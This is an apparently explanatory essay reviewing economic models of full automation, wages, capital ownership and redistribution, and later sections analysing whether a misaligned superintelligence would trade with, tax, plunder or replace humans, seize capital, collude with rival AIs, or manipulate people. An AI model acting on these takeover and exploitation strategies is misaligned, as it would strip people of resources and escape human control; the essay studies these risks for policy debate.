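Two extensions have opposite effects on wages. If production also requires a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, and a tenth of income goes to its owners, wages peak after about 10 years and then fall, even when human tasks have no maximum complexity. Labour stops being scarce after about 25 years. If machines also automate research, technology improves so fast that wages rise again despite full automation. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter but do not combine them in one model, so it remains unclear whether wages would rise or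 fall in the long run.

### The wage in units of computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives the copying argument a precise form. He assumes that computers can do any kind of work, including physical work through machines, if they have enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. In the simplest case the economy's output becomes

Y = A · (Q + c · H)

where Q is total computing power, H is the number of workers, *c* is the computing power it would take to do one worker's job, and A is the output from a unit of computing power. A worker therefore earns A · c. If replacing a nurse for an hour would use computing power that could otherwise produce 30 dollars' worth of goods, the nurse earns 30 dollars an hour.

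Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and his examples include energy, logistics and science. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and literature, can stay fixed while everything else expands. He shows that computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. If only humans did a bottleneck task, its quantity would stay fixed while everything else grew, so moving computing power to it would become worthwhile. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because so many of them are available that their wages fall below the cost of replacing them.

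Wages therefore stop growing with the economy, and the labour share, the part of total income paid for human work, tends to zero. Restrepo illustrates this with estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all computers together might one day perform 10^54. For eight billion people, that would put the labour share below one part in 10^26. But he puts today's total at about 10^21, so even at the low estimate for the brain, computing power would have to grow about 80,000-fold before the ceiling on the labour share fell to one half. The limit is therefore of little use for predicting the next decade. The brain figures are also only a stand-in for the computing power AI would need to do the same jobs.

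Wages can be good even if labour's share of income is near zero, and Restrepo proves that total wages would never fall below their level before AGI. If 1 per cent of the workforce moved to a zone without AGI and worked as before, they would produce what 1 per cent of the workforce used to produce. If they had been earning less than that in the AGI economy, their move would raise total output, which is impossible in an economy that already produces as efficiently as it can.

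Restrepo's wage guarantee is compatible with Korinek and Suh's result because the two models have different starting points. Workers in Restrepo's economy before AGI have no computers or other capital, so they are guaranteed only what they could produce without it. In Korinek and Suh's model, that amount is 0.5, which is what workers earn after full automation. Workers today earn much more than they could without factories and tools. If they moved to a zone without AGI, they would have to pay as much for factories and tools as AI firms would.

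Land creates the same difficulty. Restrepo acknowledges that if land or energy is scarce, the zone must compete with the AGI economy for it, and the guarantee on wages fails. He replies that wages plus land rents would still rise, so AGI can't make people collectively worse off, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". His reply depends on people owning the land and energy. Even if humanity as a whole does own them, a person who rents a home and has only labour to sell could still be poorer.

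### Teams, savings and the remaining jobs

Two models from late 2026 cover the path towards a post-labour economy in more detail. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) accept that scarce human experts lose their wage premium when AI expertise can be copied for the cost of computing power. But they argue that firms hire teams, and a team can be far better than its members are individually.

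In the paper's main example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. The product needs both skills, so competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which penalises the weaker skill. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers has a competence of 5. When writers join an economy of coders, a coder's wage rises from 1.49 to 4.13, even though the coders' skills haven't changed. Copies of one AI model all have the same weaknesses, so an AI system can beat the average person on every test and still do worse than a team of people.

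Wages could therefore hold up for longer than we would predict from tests of individual ability. This protection disappears if AI systems are better than every human at every skill, including coordination. Imas and colleagues find that once AI agents coordinate well enough, the market can shift suddenly towards large firms made up mostly of AI. They also find that changes in how firms organise themselves can reverse the effect of a new technology on wages. They stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts.

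*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) examines how automation is funded. Part of the investment comes from workers' savings, so automation can undermine its own funding if it cuts labour income too quickly. For a while, continued automation may therefore depend on workers having enough income to save.

The dependence ends at what Edhan and Hellman call breakaway, when owners of physical capital and "artificial labour" can finance all further automation from their savings. Artificial labour is AI that does a person's work but that investors can own and multiply like capital. Accumulating it always enlarges the pool of non-labour savings. It also lowers human labour income if AI and people are close enough substitutes, and raises it otherwise. Near full automation, total labour income can shrink because few jobs still need a human, even while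 average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises. Statistics on average pay would then look reassuring because they leave out people who no longer have jobs.

### Paying for a human

People might keep paying for services because a human provides them. Restrepo doubts that this preference would last if there were enough computing power. He asks whether patients would insist on a human therapist if an AI system as skilled as the world's best therapists were available at any hour, and whether parents would turn down a better diagnosis for a sick child in order to deal with a human.

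His examples are persuasive for services that people buy for a result. They are weaker for a live concert or a religious ceremony, where the customer may want to know that a person is performing it. No amount of computing power can supply that, so Restrepo's premise that computers can do all work fails for such services. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) works out the consequence for physical tasks that machines can never do, and the mathematics would be the same for human-made services. If output is

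Y = A · C^(1−β) · P^β

where C is cognitive work and P is the physical work that only humans can do, the labour share settles at β instead of falling to zero. With β at 5 per cent and an economy 100 times as large as today's, workers would earn five times today's entire output. Even a small lasting preference for human work could therefore make people rich.

Several things have to be true for this to happen. The formula assumes that customers always spend the same fraction of their income on human work. If they readily switch to other goods as those get cheaper, the fraction can shrink towards zero. Customers also have to be able to tell a human from a machine. Korinek and Suh mention a robot priest with more emotional intelligence than a human one, which might make deliberate mistakes to pass as human. There has to be enough such work for everyone, not just for the best singers. Finally,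 customers need money to pay for it. When most income goes to the owners of capital, workers depend on how much those owners choose to spend on human work, and AI systems that own capital may not want human company.

A government could also reserve some jobs for humans by law, as societies might do for judges or lawmakers. Korinek and Suh call these nostalgic jobs. They calculate what would happen if a government slowed automation to maximise wages in the scenario where AI could otherwise do everything within 20 years. The government steps in after about 14 years, and wages keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. But the economy forgoes a growing share of its potential output, eventually almost 100 per cent. By then, letting machines do the work and giving people money would cost far less.

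### Who owns the machines

If wages no longer support people, income from capital has to, and ownership of capital today is very unequal. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel start from Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. Workers can use only so many tools, so when the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. Once machines no longer need workers, this correction stops, and capital's share of income, which has been between 20 and 40 per cent in rich countries, rises to 100 per cent.

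Income would then be distributed the way capital is. Economists often measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Many others own little besides a house, and a cheap house in Kansas City, for example, doesn't help build or run robots. AI start-ups may gain the most, but mostly only large private investors can invest in them.

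Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95 if everyone pays the same tax rate, saves the same fraction of income, earns the same return and suffers no shocks to wealth. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. If some people persistently save more or earn higher returns, inequality keeps growing. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn a 10 per cent return each year. One reinvests 90 per cent of its income and the other reinvests 50 per cent. After a century, the first is about 42 times as rich as the second.

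The second family is nevertheless about 130 times as rich as it was at the start. Inequality is different from poverty, and a Gini coefficient does not show how much the poorest people have to live on. The coefficient is 0.95 if 5 per cent of people share all income equally and the rest have none. It is also 0.95 if the richest 1 per cent get 96 per cent of income and everyone else shares the remaining 4 per cent equally. If average income were 100 times today's, 95 per cent of people in the first case would still have no income, while 99 per cent of people in the second would have about four times today's average.

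Trammell and Patel conclude that, unless the rich become more generous than ever before, a global and highly progressive tax on capital or its income is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) disputes this conclusion and the claim that labour's share of income will go to zero. He points out that the argument conflates several separate questions, such as how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who bears a tax. If a capital tax discourages investment, for instance, it may lower output and wages, and so fall partly on people who own no capital.

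In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel's essay, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the key assumptions in economic debates about AI often go unstated and are sometimes absurd. Trammell and Patel do state that they are applying Piketty's model to a world of full automation. But they also assume that humans will own the AIs. They describe the entrepreneurs of the future as pieces of capital that people own and bequeath, and however unequal their world becomes, humans own all of it.

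### AI systems as owners

A paper from September 2026 relaxes that assumption. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, write output as

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Here K is physical capital, including computers and robots, H is human cognitive work and AI is software. Every machine needs instructions, which can come from people or from AI, so capital and instructions are complements. The relation between H and AI changes with the scenario:

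- *AI as a tool.* People and software need each other. Software becomes so abundant that its share of income falls to zero, while capital and human work both keep a share.
- *Partial automation.* AI does some essential tasks alone, but others still need people. AI's share may rise for a long time, but human work again becomes the bottleneck and the long-run shares are the same as with tools.
- *Full automation.* AI can do every essential task. The human share goes to zero. The share of AI software goes to zero as well, because software can spread to all available hardware, and hardware becomes the scarce factor. In the long run, capital gets everything.

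Growiec and colleagues then assume that a fraction ζ of capital and AI belongs to owners outside the population, who could be foreign investors or autonomous AI systems that manage their own income. Both kinds of owner have the same effect on inequality within the population, because the population doesn't receive the income.

In one version, AI systems respect human property and accumulate capital alongside humans. Growiec and colleagues expect ζ to approach 1 as the human share of the economy shrinks towards zero. Inequality among humans might fall, because the most unequal kinds of income would go to AI. Statistics that covered only human households could therefore show falling inequality while humans were losing nearly all of the world's capital.

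Humans could own a shrinking share of capital without becoming poor. If AI systems replace the thrifty family in the earlier example and humans replace the other family, the human share of capital falls from half to about 2 per cent in a century, but human wealth still grows about 130-fold. Competition for land, energy or minerals could make humans poor, however, by raising the price of necessities. Landowners would be partly protected because their rents would rise too, as in the land-and-machines example, but people who own only their labour would not have this protection.

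Growiec and colleagues also describe a version in which AI systems stop respecting human property and seize all physical capital. The AI systems then decide human incomes, which could be zero, and redistribution policy becomes irrelevant. The researchers state that their whole policy analysis assumes this does not happen.

### Redistribution

Under that assumption, Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals. Universal basic income is an equal, unconditional payment to everyone. Universal basic capital gives everyone an equal stake in the capital stock. Their results for the long run after full automation are:

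| Policy | Does it spread ownership of capital? | Effect on income inequality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal basic capital | Yes | Lower |
| Tax on capital or computing power, paid out as basic income | No | Lower |
| Sale of permits to build robots and computers, paid out as basic income | No | Lower |
| Tax on land or energy, paid out as basic income | No | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on consumption, paid out as basic income | No | Somewhat lower |
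| Tax on AI software or its use, paid out as basic income | No | None |

The tax on AI software eventually fails because the software ends up earning almost no income. It can help in the short run, when AI firms still earn a large share. Land can be taxed because nobody can move it abroad, but natural resources currently earn less than 5 per cent of income, according to Trammell and Patel. A tax on consumption works only if the owners consume. Korinek and Lockwood found that it could be one of the main taxes during the transition, but if AI systems use resources for purposes other than human consumption, a government has to tax capital directly.

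A fixed basic income becomes trivial as the economy grows, so a government would have to tie it to capital income, and owners would have reason to lobby against that. Universal basic capital grows automatically with the capital stock, but its recipients must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would soon concentrate again. Capital can also move abroad more easily than workers, so most of these policies would work better with international agreement.

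Growiec and colleagues judge the policies mainly by the variance of incomes, which is a poor guide to whether people can survive. A basic income doesn't change the variance because everyone gets the same amount, even though a person with no other income needs the payment to eat. By this measure, only the tax that pays for the basic income reduces inequality.

Korinek's earlier work on AI agents offers three options that are closer to the problem of survival. The first is a subsistence income, but a sum that buys enough food today may not do so after machines have bid up the price of land and energy. The second is to reserve resources for humans, such as farmland that AI agents may not buy. This protects the supply of necessities directly but gives up whatever the machines could have produced there. The third is to steer technology towards machines that raise the demand for human work. This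 changes the production function but not ownership, so it helps only as long as people's work remains worth paying for, and Korinek and Suh's calculation suggests that the sacrifice needed to keep it so could become enormous.

### Same output, different incomes

A model can calculate each person's income once an economist has specified who owns the capital and who pays which taxes. Given the price of necessities, it can also calculate how many people fall below subsistence. An example with invented numbers shows how much these results depend on each assumption. Suppose that wages are zero and capital earns 1,000 units a year. There are 100 people, each needs one unit to live, and 20 of them own equal shares of all human-owned capital. The government taxes capital income at a flat rate and shares out the revenue equally.

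| Share of capital owned by AI | Tax on capital income | Who pays it | Income of each human owner | Income of everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | None | Nobody | 50 | 0 |
| 0% | 10% | Human owners | 46 | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | Human owners only | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 10% | Human and AI owners | 5.5 | 1 |

Output is the same in every row. When humans own all the capital and there is no tax, 80 people have no income. When AI systems own nine tenths of the capital, a 10 per cent tax on all of it gives everybody enough to live on. If that tax applies only to human owners, the same 80 people get a tenth of what they need. Even a 100 per cent tax on human owners would then yield only one unit per person, which is just enough for everyone to survive and leaves the owners nothing to reinvest.

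These incomes are for one year. The next year's incomes depend on how much each owner reinvests. How much an income is worth to someone whose work nobody needs is a separate question about welfare. In the last row, the lives of 80 people depend on AI owners giving 90 units every year to a government that can offer the owners only the continued protection of their property in return.

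## Whether stronger AI would trade with humans or take from them

AI owners more powerful than the government could refuse to pay such taxes and could take whatever capital the humans still have. Models that assume property rights are respected rule this out. To predict whether humans would keep what they own, an economist has to drop that assumption and ask why a stronger party would respect a weaker party's property.

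*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) examines whether a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, would trade with humans or take from them. The AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants, for example, to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which humans own, and can either buy it or steal it. Thompson considers four cases, each with humans in a weaker position than the last, and finds a possible reason for the AI to show restraint in each.

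### Theft that humans can punish

In the mildest case, humans have a government that can punish the AI by fining it or by cutting off its electricity, computing power or internet access. The AI moves first. It gets E if it trades, S if it steals and humans don't punish it, and −P if it steals and they do, where S > E > −P. Humans lose H if they leave a theft unpunished, and C if they take the zinc back and punish the AI.

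One solves such a game by working backward from the last move. Once the AI has stolen, humans punish it only if C, their loss from punishing, is smaller than H, their loss from the theft. The AI can predict this, so it trades when C is smaller than H and steals otherwise. If C is 4, for instance, humans will punish a theft of 10 but not a theft of 3.

Thompson compares this to the way societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. But an AI that can steal 3 without punishment might do so repeatedly. Humans could punish small thefts at a loss to discourage later ones, but a game with a single theft leaves this out. Enforcement probably also becomes more expensive as the AI's abilities grow, since a more capable AI is harder to catch and to switch off.

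AI agents acted outside their authorised scope in several incidents in 2026, but they were far from superintelligent, so this is only weak evidence about what an AI would do if nobody could stop it.

### Rival AIs and a patient monopolist

Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each controlling its own territory. Humans can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The game now repeats forever, and the local AI can either steal everything or skim, which means taking little enough that humans stay.

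The choice depends on the AI's discount factor *d*, the weight it puts on next period's income compared with this period's. An AI with a *d* of 0.9 values 100 units next period as much as 90 now. If it skims T every period, the total value is

T + dT + d²T + … = T/(1 − d)

If it steals everything, it gets S once. Humans then flee, and it gets a smaller amount *s* in each later period, so the total is S + ds/(1 − d). Skimming is at least as good when

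d ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

With S = 100, T = 50 and s = 20, the AI skims if its discount factor is at least 0.625.

The threat to leave works only if humans expect better treatment elsewhere. Thompson assumes they would get it, and suggests that a rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent. He doesn't work out whether the rival would itself choose to steal or to skim. Humans also can't take mines and farmland with them, and rivals might agree not to compete for humans.

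If there is only one AI, or if rival AIs collude, humans have no better AI to turn to. Thompson argues that they may still avoid losing everything. People who have lost everything have little reason to go on producing, so stealing everything reduces the AI's later income to *s*, as before. The AI can instead tax humans and leave them enough that they keep working. This is better for the AI than theft under the same condition as before, with T now standing for the tax. Thompson takes the idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting hold on a territory has an "encompassing interest" in its output. Such an AI might even commit itself to a fixed tax rate if this made humans produce more.

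Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it could keep backup copies of itself and has no natural lifespan. He warns against giving AIs short-term preferences, because a powerful AI that cared only about the present would have no reason to leave humans anything for next year. Some safety researchers have proposed such preferences to make AIs less likely to seek power.

But a long life doesn't guarantee patience in this sense. An agent that can invest what it seizes will compare later income with the return on that investment. If its capital could more than double every period, 100 units next period would be worth less than 50 now. In a fast-growing economy, even an immortal AI might therefore prefer to take everything at once.

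The protection also covers only people whose output the AI wants. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery and concludes that a patient AI would provide food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could extract. That reasoning gives the AI no reason to feed someone who will never work again.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's hardest case, the AI has only one chance to take from humans, perhaps because many other AIs are competing for the same zinc, so it has no future income from them to protect. Thompson adapts the economist Peter Leeson's model of bandits and their victims in precolonial west central Africa. In that model, the weaker side protects itself by having nothing worth stealing.

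Humans move first. If they produce a lot of zinc, the AI steals it. If they produce only what they need for themselves, the AI can steal that small amount, ignore them, or pay now for zinc they will produce later. Suppose zinc from trade is worth 40 to the AI, and its best use of the same time and energy elsewhere is worth 30. The AI discounts the value of the zinc because it arrives later, so it pays in advance if its discount factor over the delay is at least 30/40, or 0.75. Otherwise it leaves humans alone at subsistence. Humans deliver what they promised because the AI would otherwise take what little they have.

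Thompson describes his cases as progressively worse for humans, but by his own ranking of payoffs, humans do better in this case than under the monopolist. If the AI is patient enough to pay in advance, humans get the full benefit of trade instead of paying tribute.

Whether a stronger AI would trade with humans or take from them depends on what it wants. It can't steal refined zinc that nobody has produced yet, but it could take the ore in the ground, and the land and sunlight that humans use, even if people refused to work. The model also leaves out the possibility that the AI takes back its payment or forces people to work, which a much stronger party might well consider.

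### When the AI can replace humans

In all four cases, the AI wants something from humans that it can't get more cheaply without them. Thompson uses comparative advantage to defend this claim, since the AI's processing power may be worth more for designing nanomachines than for making zinc. The argument fails, as it does for human wages, if the AI can cheaply run more copies of itself.

Adding replacement to the monopolist's choices can reverse the effect of patience. Suppose that humans produce 100 units per period and the AI has three options:

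- *Plunder:* take 100 once, after which humans produce nothing.
- *Tribute:* take 50 every period.
- *Replacement:* pay 1,000 once for machines that use the humans' land and energy and yield 300 every period, starting now.

Plunder is worth 100, tribute 50/(1 − d) and replacement 300/(1 − d) − 1,000. For different discount factors this gives:

| Discount factor | Plunder | Tribute | Replacement | What the AI does |
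| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 100 | 83 | −500 | Plunders |
| 0.6 | 100 | 125 | −250 | Takes tribute |
| 0.75 | 100 | 200 | 200 | Tribute or replacement |
| 0.9 | 100 | 500 | 2,000 | Replaces humans |

The AI does best by plundering humans if its patience is below 0.5, by taking tribute from them between 0.5 and 0.75, and by replacing them above 0.75. In Thompson's model, a more patient AI is safer for humans. In this example, that is true only up to 0.75, above which patience makes the AI willing to invest in a world without them.

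If a period is a year, the AI would not need unusual patience to prefer replacement. The threshold discount factor of 0.75 corresponds to an annual interest rate of 33 per cent, while an investor content with 5 per cent has a factor of about 0.95.

Humans couldn't save themselves by offering more tribute. If they handed over 70 units instead of 50, the threshold for replacement would rise only from 0.75 to about 0.77, because they can't match machines that yield 300. The cost of the machines has a much larger effect. If they cost 5,000, the threshold would be 0.95. If they cost 500, it would be 0.5, and tribute wouldn't be strictly the best choice at any discount factor. Since costs tend to fall as technology improves, the AI might collect tribute for years and replace humans later.

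The numbers are invented. An economist who thought machines would never outproduce people could set the machines' yield at 50 or less, and the AI would then never replace anyone. But the example shows that Thompson's result needs a fourth condition besides those on punishment, escape and patience, which is that the AI must lose more than it gains by replacing humans.

In his conclusion, Thompson thinks a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal but might harm humans as a side effect, much as a factory pollutes a river. He suggests humans could pay it to be more careful, but doesn't explain what they would pay with. An AI that needs nothing humans make might still want their land, and if it is strong enough, it can take the land without bargaining.

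### What humans can withhold or destroy

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) presents a bargaining model in which the AI's need for humans can vary. The two sides divide one unit of resources, and humans get a share *x*. The AI reaches full productivity only if *x* is at least *m*, the share humans need to maintain the labour, institutions and infrastructure the AI relies on. Without this support, the AI is only a fraction θ as productive. If θ is 0, the AI can produce nothing alone, and if θ is 1, it doesn't need humans.

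An AI that cares nothing for humans compares the part of full output it would keep by cooperating, 1 − x, with the part it could produce alone, θ. Let *h* be the share that makes humans exactly as well off as they were before AI. Both sides can gain from cooperation only if

θ < 1 − max(m, h)

In the version that Mohseni uses for calculations, *h*, the share of all resources that humans need to match their former standard of living, is 1/*s*, where *s* is how many times more productive AI has made the resources in human hands. If *s* is 20, humans need 5 per cent. If keeping human society running takes 10 per cent, both sides can gain as long as the AI could produce less than 90 per cent of its full output without people.

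The AI's capability doesn't appear in this condition because greater capability multiplies what the AI gets from cooperation and what it gets alone by the same factor. An AI a million times as productive as humanity could still gain by sharing with humans if it couldn't run its power stations without them. A weaker AI with a complete robotic supply chain might have no reason to share anything.

When θ reaches 1, humans can still get something by threatening to cause damage. For an uncaring AI to leave them better off than before, they must be able to destroy a larger fraction of its output than the share they need, which is 5 per cent in the example. As the AI produces more, the same amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of its output, so the threat weakens even if humans keep every weapon they have.

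Mohseni assumes that θ rises with capability, so the AI's independence is an assumption of the model and not a result. Mohseni also notes that the AI might still depend on humans if new tasks for them keep appearing. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs because the amount of AI is limited. But Mohseni points out that even Smith makes an exception for the case where energy can be turned into computing power, because starving humans to make more AI could then be profitable.

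Humans may end up worse off even if the two sides reach an agreement. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. If the AI would take half of humanity's farmland without a deal, humans might sign away a third to prevent it. The agreement would be peaceful and voluntary and could be efficient, yet it could leave people worse off than if AI had never existed.

### Whether the law would hold

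In 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned of human extinction, disputed some people's hope that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because it could find so much more elsewhere. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but he argued that a superintelligence might not give up even that small a share. The same fraction of a 170-billion-dollar fortune is about 77 dollars, and billionaires don't give 77 dollars to everyone who wants it.

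The replacement example leads to a similar conclusion. If other planets are easier to develop, the AI may start there. But it still has to decide separately whether to put machines on the land that humans use, and at a discount factor of 0.9 the machines are worth four times as much as the tribute. Empty planets delay that decision, but the machines remain worth more than the tribute unless the AI eventually has enough of everything or has a reason to keep humans around.

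A related objection comes from Sotala and Yampolskiy, whom Mohseni cites. They argue that gains from trade protect humans only if the AI lacks the will or the opportunity to eliminate them and trade with something better. Humans do much the same when they clear a forest to build houses, because even if the forest was useful, they can get more from the site without it.

Matthew Barnett, who has written on the economics of AI, thinks these arguments don't account for how unequal parties usually behave. Billionaires do pay workers far more than 77 dollars, in wages. Some countries with almost no army have powerful neighbours that trade with them instead of invading. Barnett thinks even selfish parties tend to prefer compromise because war usually leaves them worse off.

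He also expects AIs to emerge within a working legal system. Unlike horses, they can sign contracts and get rich by keeping them. In the long run AIs would enforce the law, just as humans now constrain other humans. Like Hanson, he thinks AIs might spare humans to protect rules the AIs also rely on, because robbing one group would set a precedent for robbing another.

A rough calculation shows when this fear of precedent would be enough to stop AIs from taking human wealth. Suppose humans own 2 per cent of all wealth and the AIs would divide that share in proportion to what they already have. Each AI's wealth would rise by about 2 per cent. An AI that cared only about expected wealth would refuse to take part if it thought the precedent raised its own risk of losing everything by more than about 2 percentage points. If humans owned only a ten-thousandth of all wealth, an added risk of about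 one in ten thousand would be enough to deter it. On this argument, humans become safer as their share shrinks, because AIs would gain less by robbing them.

But the risk to AIs of taking from humans might be smaller still, because a rule such as "take only from biological humans" threatens no AI. Critics of Barnett say that superintelligent systems would easily agree on such a rule and could eventually foresee that it would not harm them. Barnett doubts that they would single out biological humans. He expects AIs to have many levels of ability, since the cleverest will cost more to run, and some humans may enhance their own minds. A coalition might then form between those who work and those who live off property, and many AIs would be among the owners.

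A harder objection to answer is that Barnett's comparisons with workers and small countries both involve a weaker party that can withhold something or make conquest difficult. A billionaire pays a worker because the work is worth the wage, and an invader would have to fight people and then govern them. The comparisons support his point that unequal power alone doesn't lead to robbery, but they provide little evidence about how a party that can do neither would be treated. For that case, Barnett separately argues, in Mohseni's summary, that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. This is plausible if humans are irrelevant to its plans, but much less so if they occupy land it could use.

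The damage war does to both sides doesn't guarantee peace, because wars happen even when both would do better to settle. Political scientists attribute some of these wars to commitment problems. A party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so the declining party may attack while it still has a chance. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that commitment problems and failures of information are unusually likely between humans and AIs. Humans might start such a war, for example by trying to shut down AIs that had so far behaved well.

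An AI much cleverer than the people it trades with could harm them without breaking the law or a contract. It could sell them addictive products or persuade them to make one bad deal after another until they had almost nothing left.

### Whether AIs should own property

Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property. Currently, an AI with goals of its own can't legally earn anything by cooperating, and its owners may alter it or switch it off no matter how well it behaves. In Thompson's punishment game, these rights would raise E, the payoff from trade, and give the AI something to lose if it stole.

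The argument that AI would trade with humans also relies on opportunity cost. An AI with the goal of finding prime numbers and too few chips may prefer to use them all for the search and have humans look after its servers. In exchange, it might give them a vaccine that is easy for it to design and very valuable to them.

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade between AI and humans might not last. If the cheapest way for the AI to get more computing power is to cover the Earth with solar panels, humans may be doomed. If fusion reactors in space cost almost as little, humans may be fine. They also exclude the most capable AIs from their argument because these "may simply not need anything from humans", as Mohseni quotes them. Their proposal therefore mainly concerns the period before superintelligence, when it might keep relations peaceful while people work on other protections.

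The economist Joshua Gans had suggested nearly the opposite in 2015. His *Of Homo Economicus and Superintelligence* responds to Bostrom's warnings about a superintelligence that nobody can control. Gans points out that economists have studied imaginary superintelligent agents for over a century, because their models assume perfectly rational people. If several such agents have different preferences, need physical resources and have some limits to their abilities, they will constrain one another, and a Pareto efficient equilibrium exists.

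An efficient equilibrium can leave the landless to starve, as in Coles and Hammond's farming model, so this result alone does not protect humans. Gans himself thinks only that coexistence is more likely than not, and that it may not be happy. He blames the fate of horses on their lack of property. He would therefore secure human property, stop AIs from owning physical things, ban them from using violence, and create institutions through which AIs enforce these rules on one another.

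Gans would deny AIs the property that Salib and Goldstein want them to have. An AI that owns nothing has less reason to support the system, but one that can own and reinvest may end up with nearly all the capital, as Growiec and colleagues expect. Gans's plan keeps scarce resources in human hands only if humans can enforce a ban on AI ownership. Otherwise, they may lose the AI's goodwill without protecting those resources.

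Gans later gave a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on human enforcement. In a 2018 paper that Thompson cites, he argues that a paperclip-making AI may decide not to seize all resources because it would have to delegate the task to other AIs and might lose control of them, just as its human makers might lose control of it. Thompson sets this argument aside by assuming that his AI is strong enough to control its helpers. That seems fair for a superintelligence that has solved this control problem, but it may be wrong for earlier systems. If Gans is right, a reliable method for controlling AIs could remove this restraint on AIs as well as on humans.

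### Institutions that need people

Humans could also lose what they have without any AI breaking the law, if governments and companies stop needing people. Some writers call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to treat their citizens badly. A government funded by taxes on workers gains when they are educated and healthy. Oil revenue lets a government do without those workers, and taxes from AI companies might do the same.

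The record of resource-rich countries is less uniform than the term "resource curse" suggests. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than 8,000 dollars a year per person from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Yet between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway was already a democracy with a working civil service when it found oil. The source of a government's money evidently doesn't determine how it treats its people. Rulers may also spend on their people because they fear revolt or because voters can remove them.

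Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that economic and political elites have always depended on other people's work. Feudal lords couldn't grow their own food, and industrial employers needed healthy workers who could read. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites gave up wealth and power partly to prevent strikes and riots that would have stopped production. If AI and robots do the work, elites have less to gain from schools and hospitals. If AI also helps them suppress dissent, or if virtual worlds keep people occupied, they have less to fear from refusing to share wealth and power. On this account, nobody with power would have a material interest in paying a basic income.

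Carvalho's scenario doesn't require high measured output. He imagines a rich family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells the cars, spends the profit on food, clothing and servants, and pays tax at several stages. With advanced AI, it could convert the factory to build robots that grow its food and run its household. The family would live as well as before, but it would have no sales to tax and little of its production would appear in GDP. The tax policies that look affordable in a growth model would then lack a tax base.

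He presents this as unlikely but serious enough to prepare for, and suggests stricter competition policy and choosing some legislators by lot. In his account, the danger to most people comes from other humans, so even AIs that did exactly what their owners wanted would not help people who owned none.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to the economy, the state and culture, without assuming that any human elite stays in charge. In their account, people keep large institutions roughly in line with human interests both explicitly, through votes, purchases, strikes and boycotts, and implicitly, because institutions can't function without people. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of US GDP and labour receives about 60 per cent of income, so a company usually has to please people as customers and pay them as workers. States have likewise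 needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even the most brutal regimes risked collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken people's economic and political influence. Firms that insist on human decisions would lose business to firms that don't. Workers would lose the power to strike and much of the income they would spend. That money would go to organisations with a reason to lobby for more automation, so people would lose political influence as well.

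The result could be relative disempowerment, in which humans stay rich but control less and less of the economy. It could also be absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid humans for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction or something similar, even if no AI attacks anyone, but they don't derive a probability. They also leave open who owns the land and how governments tax it, which partly determines whether relative losses become absolute.

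This argument is in some tension with the hope that competing AIs would restrain each other. In Thompson's model, rival AIs compete for humans because humans produce something. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, rival firms and states compete by getting rid of human participation. Rivalry helps or hurts people depending on whether they are worth attracting.

### Resistance

People would probably object to losing their income and influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios give this too little attention, and that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but almost none that slows it. Societies interpret what happens to them, form movements and fight over it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. People have already gone on hunger strike against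 AI development, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly to get rules on its use.

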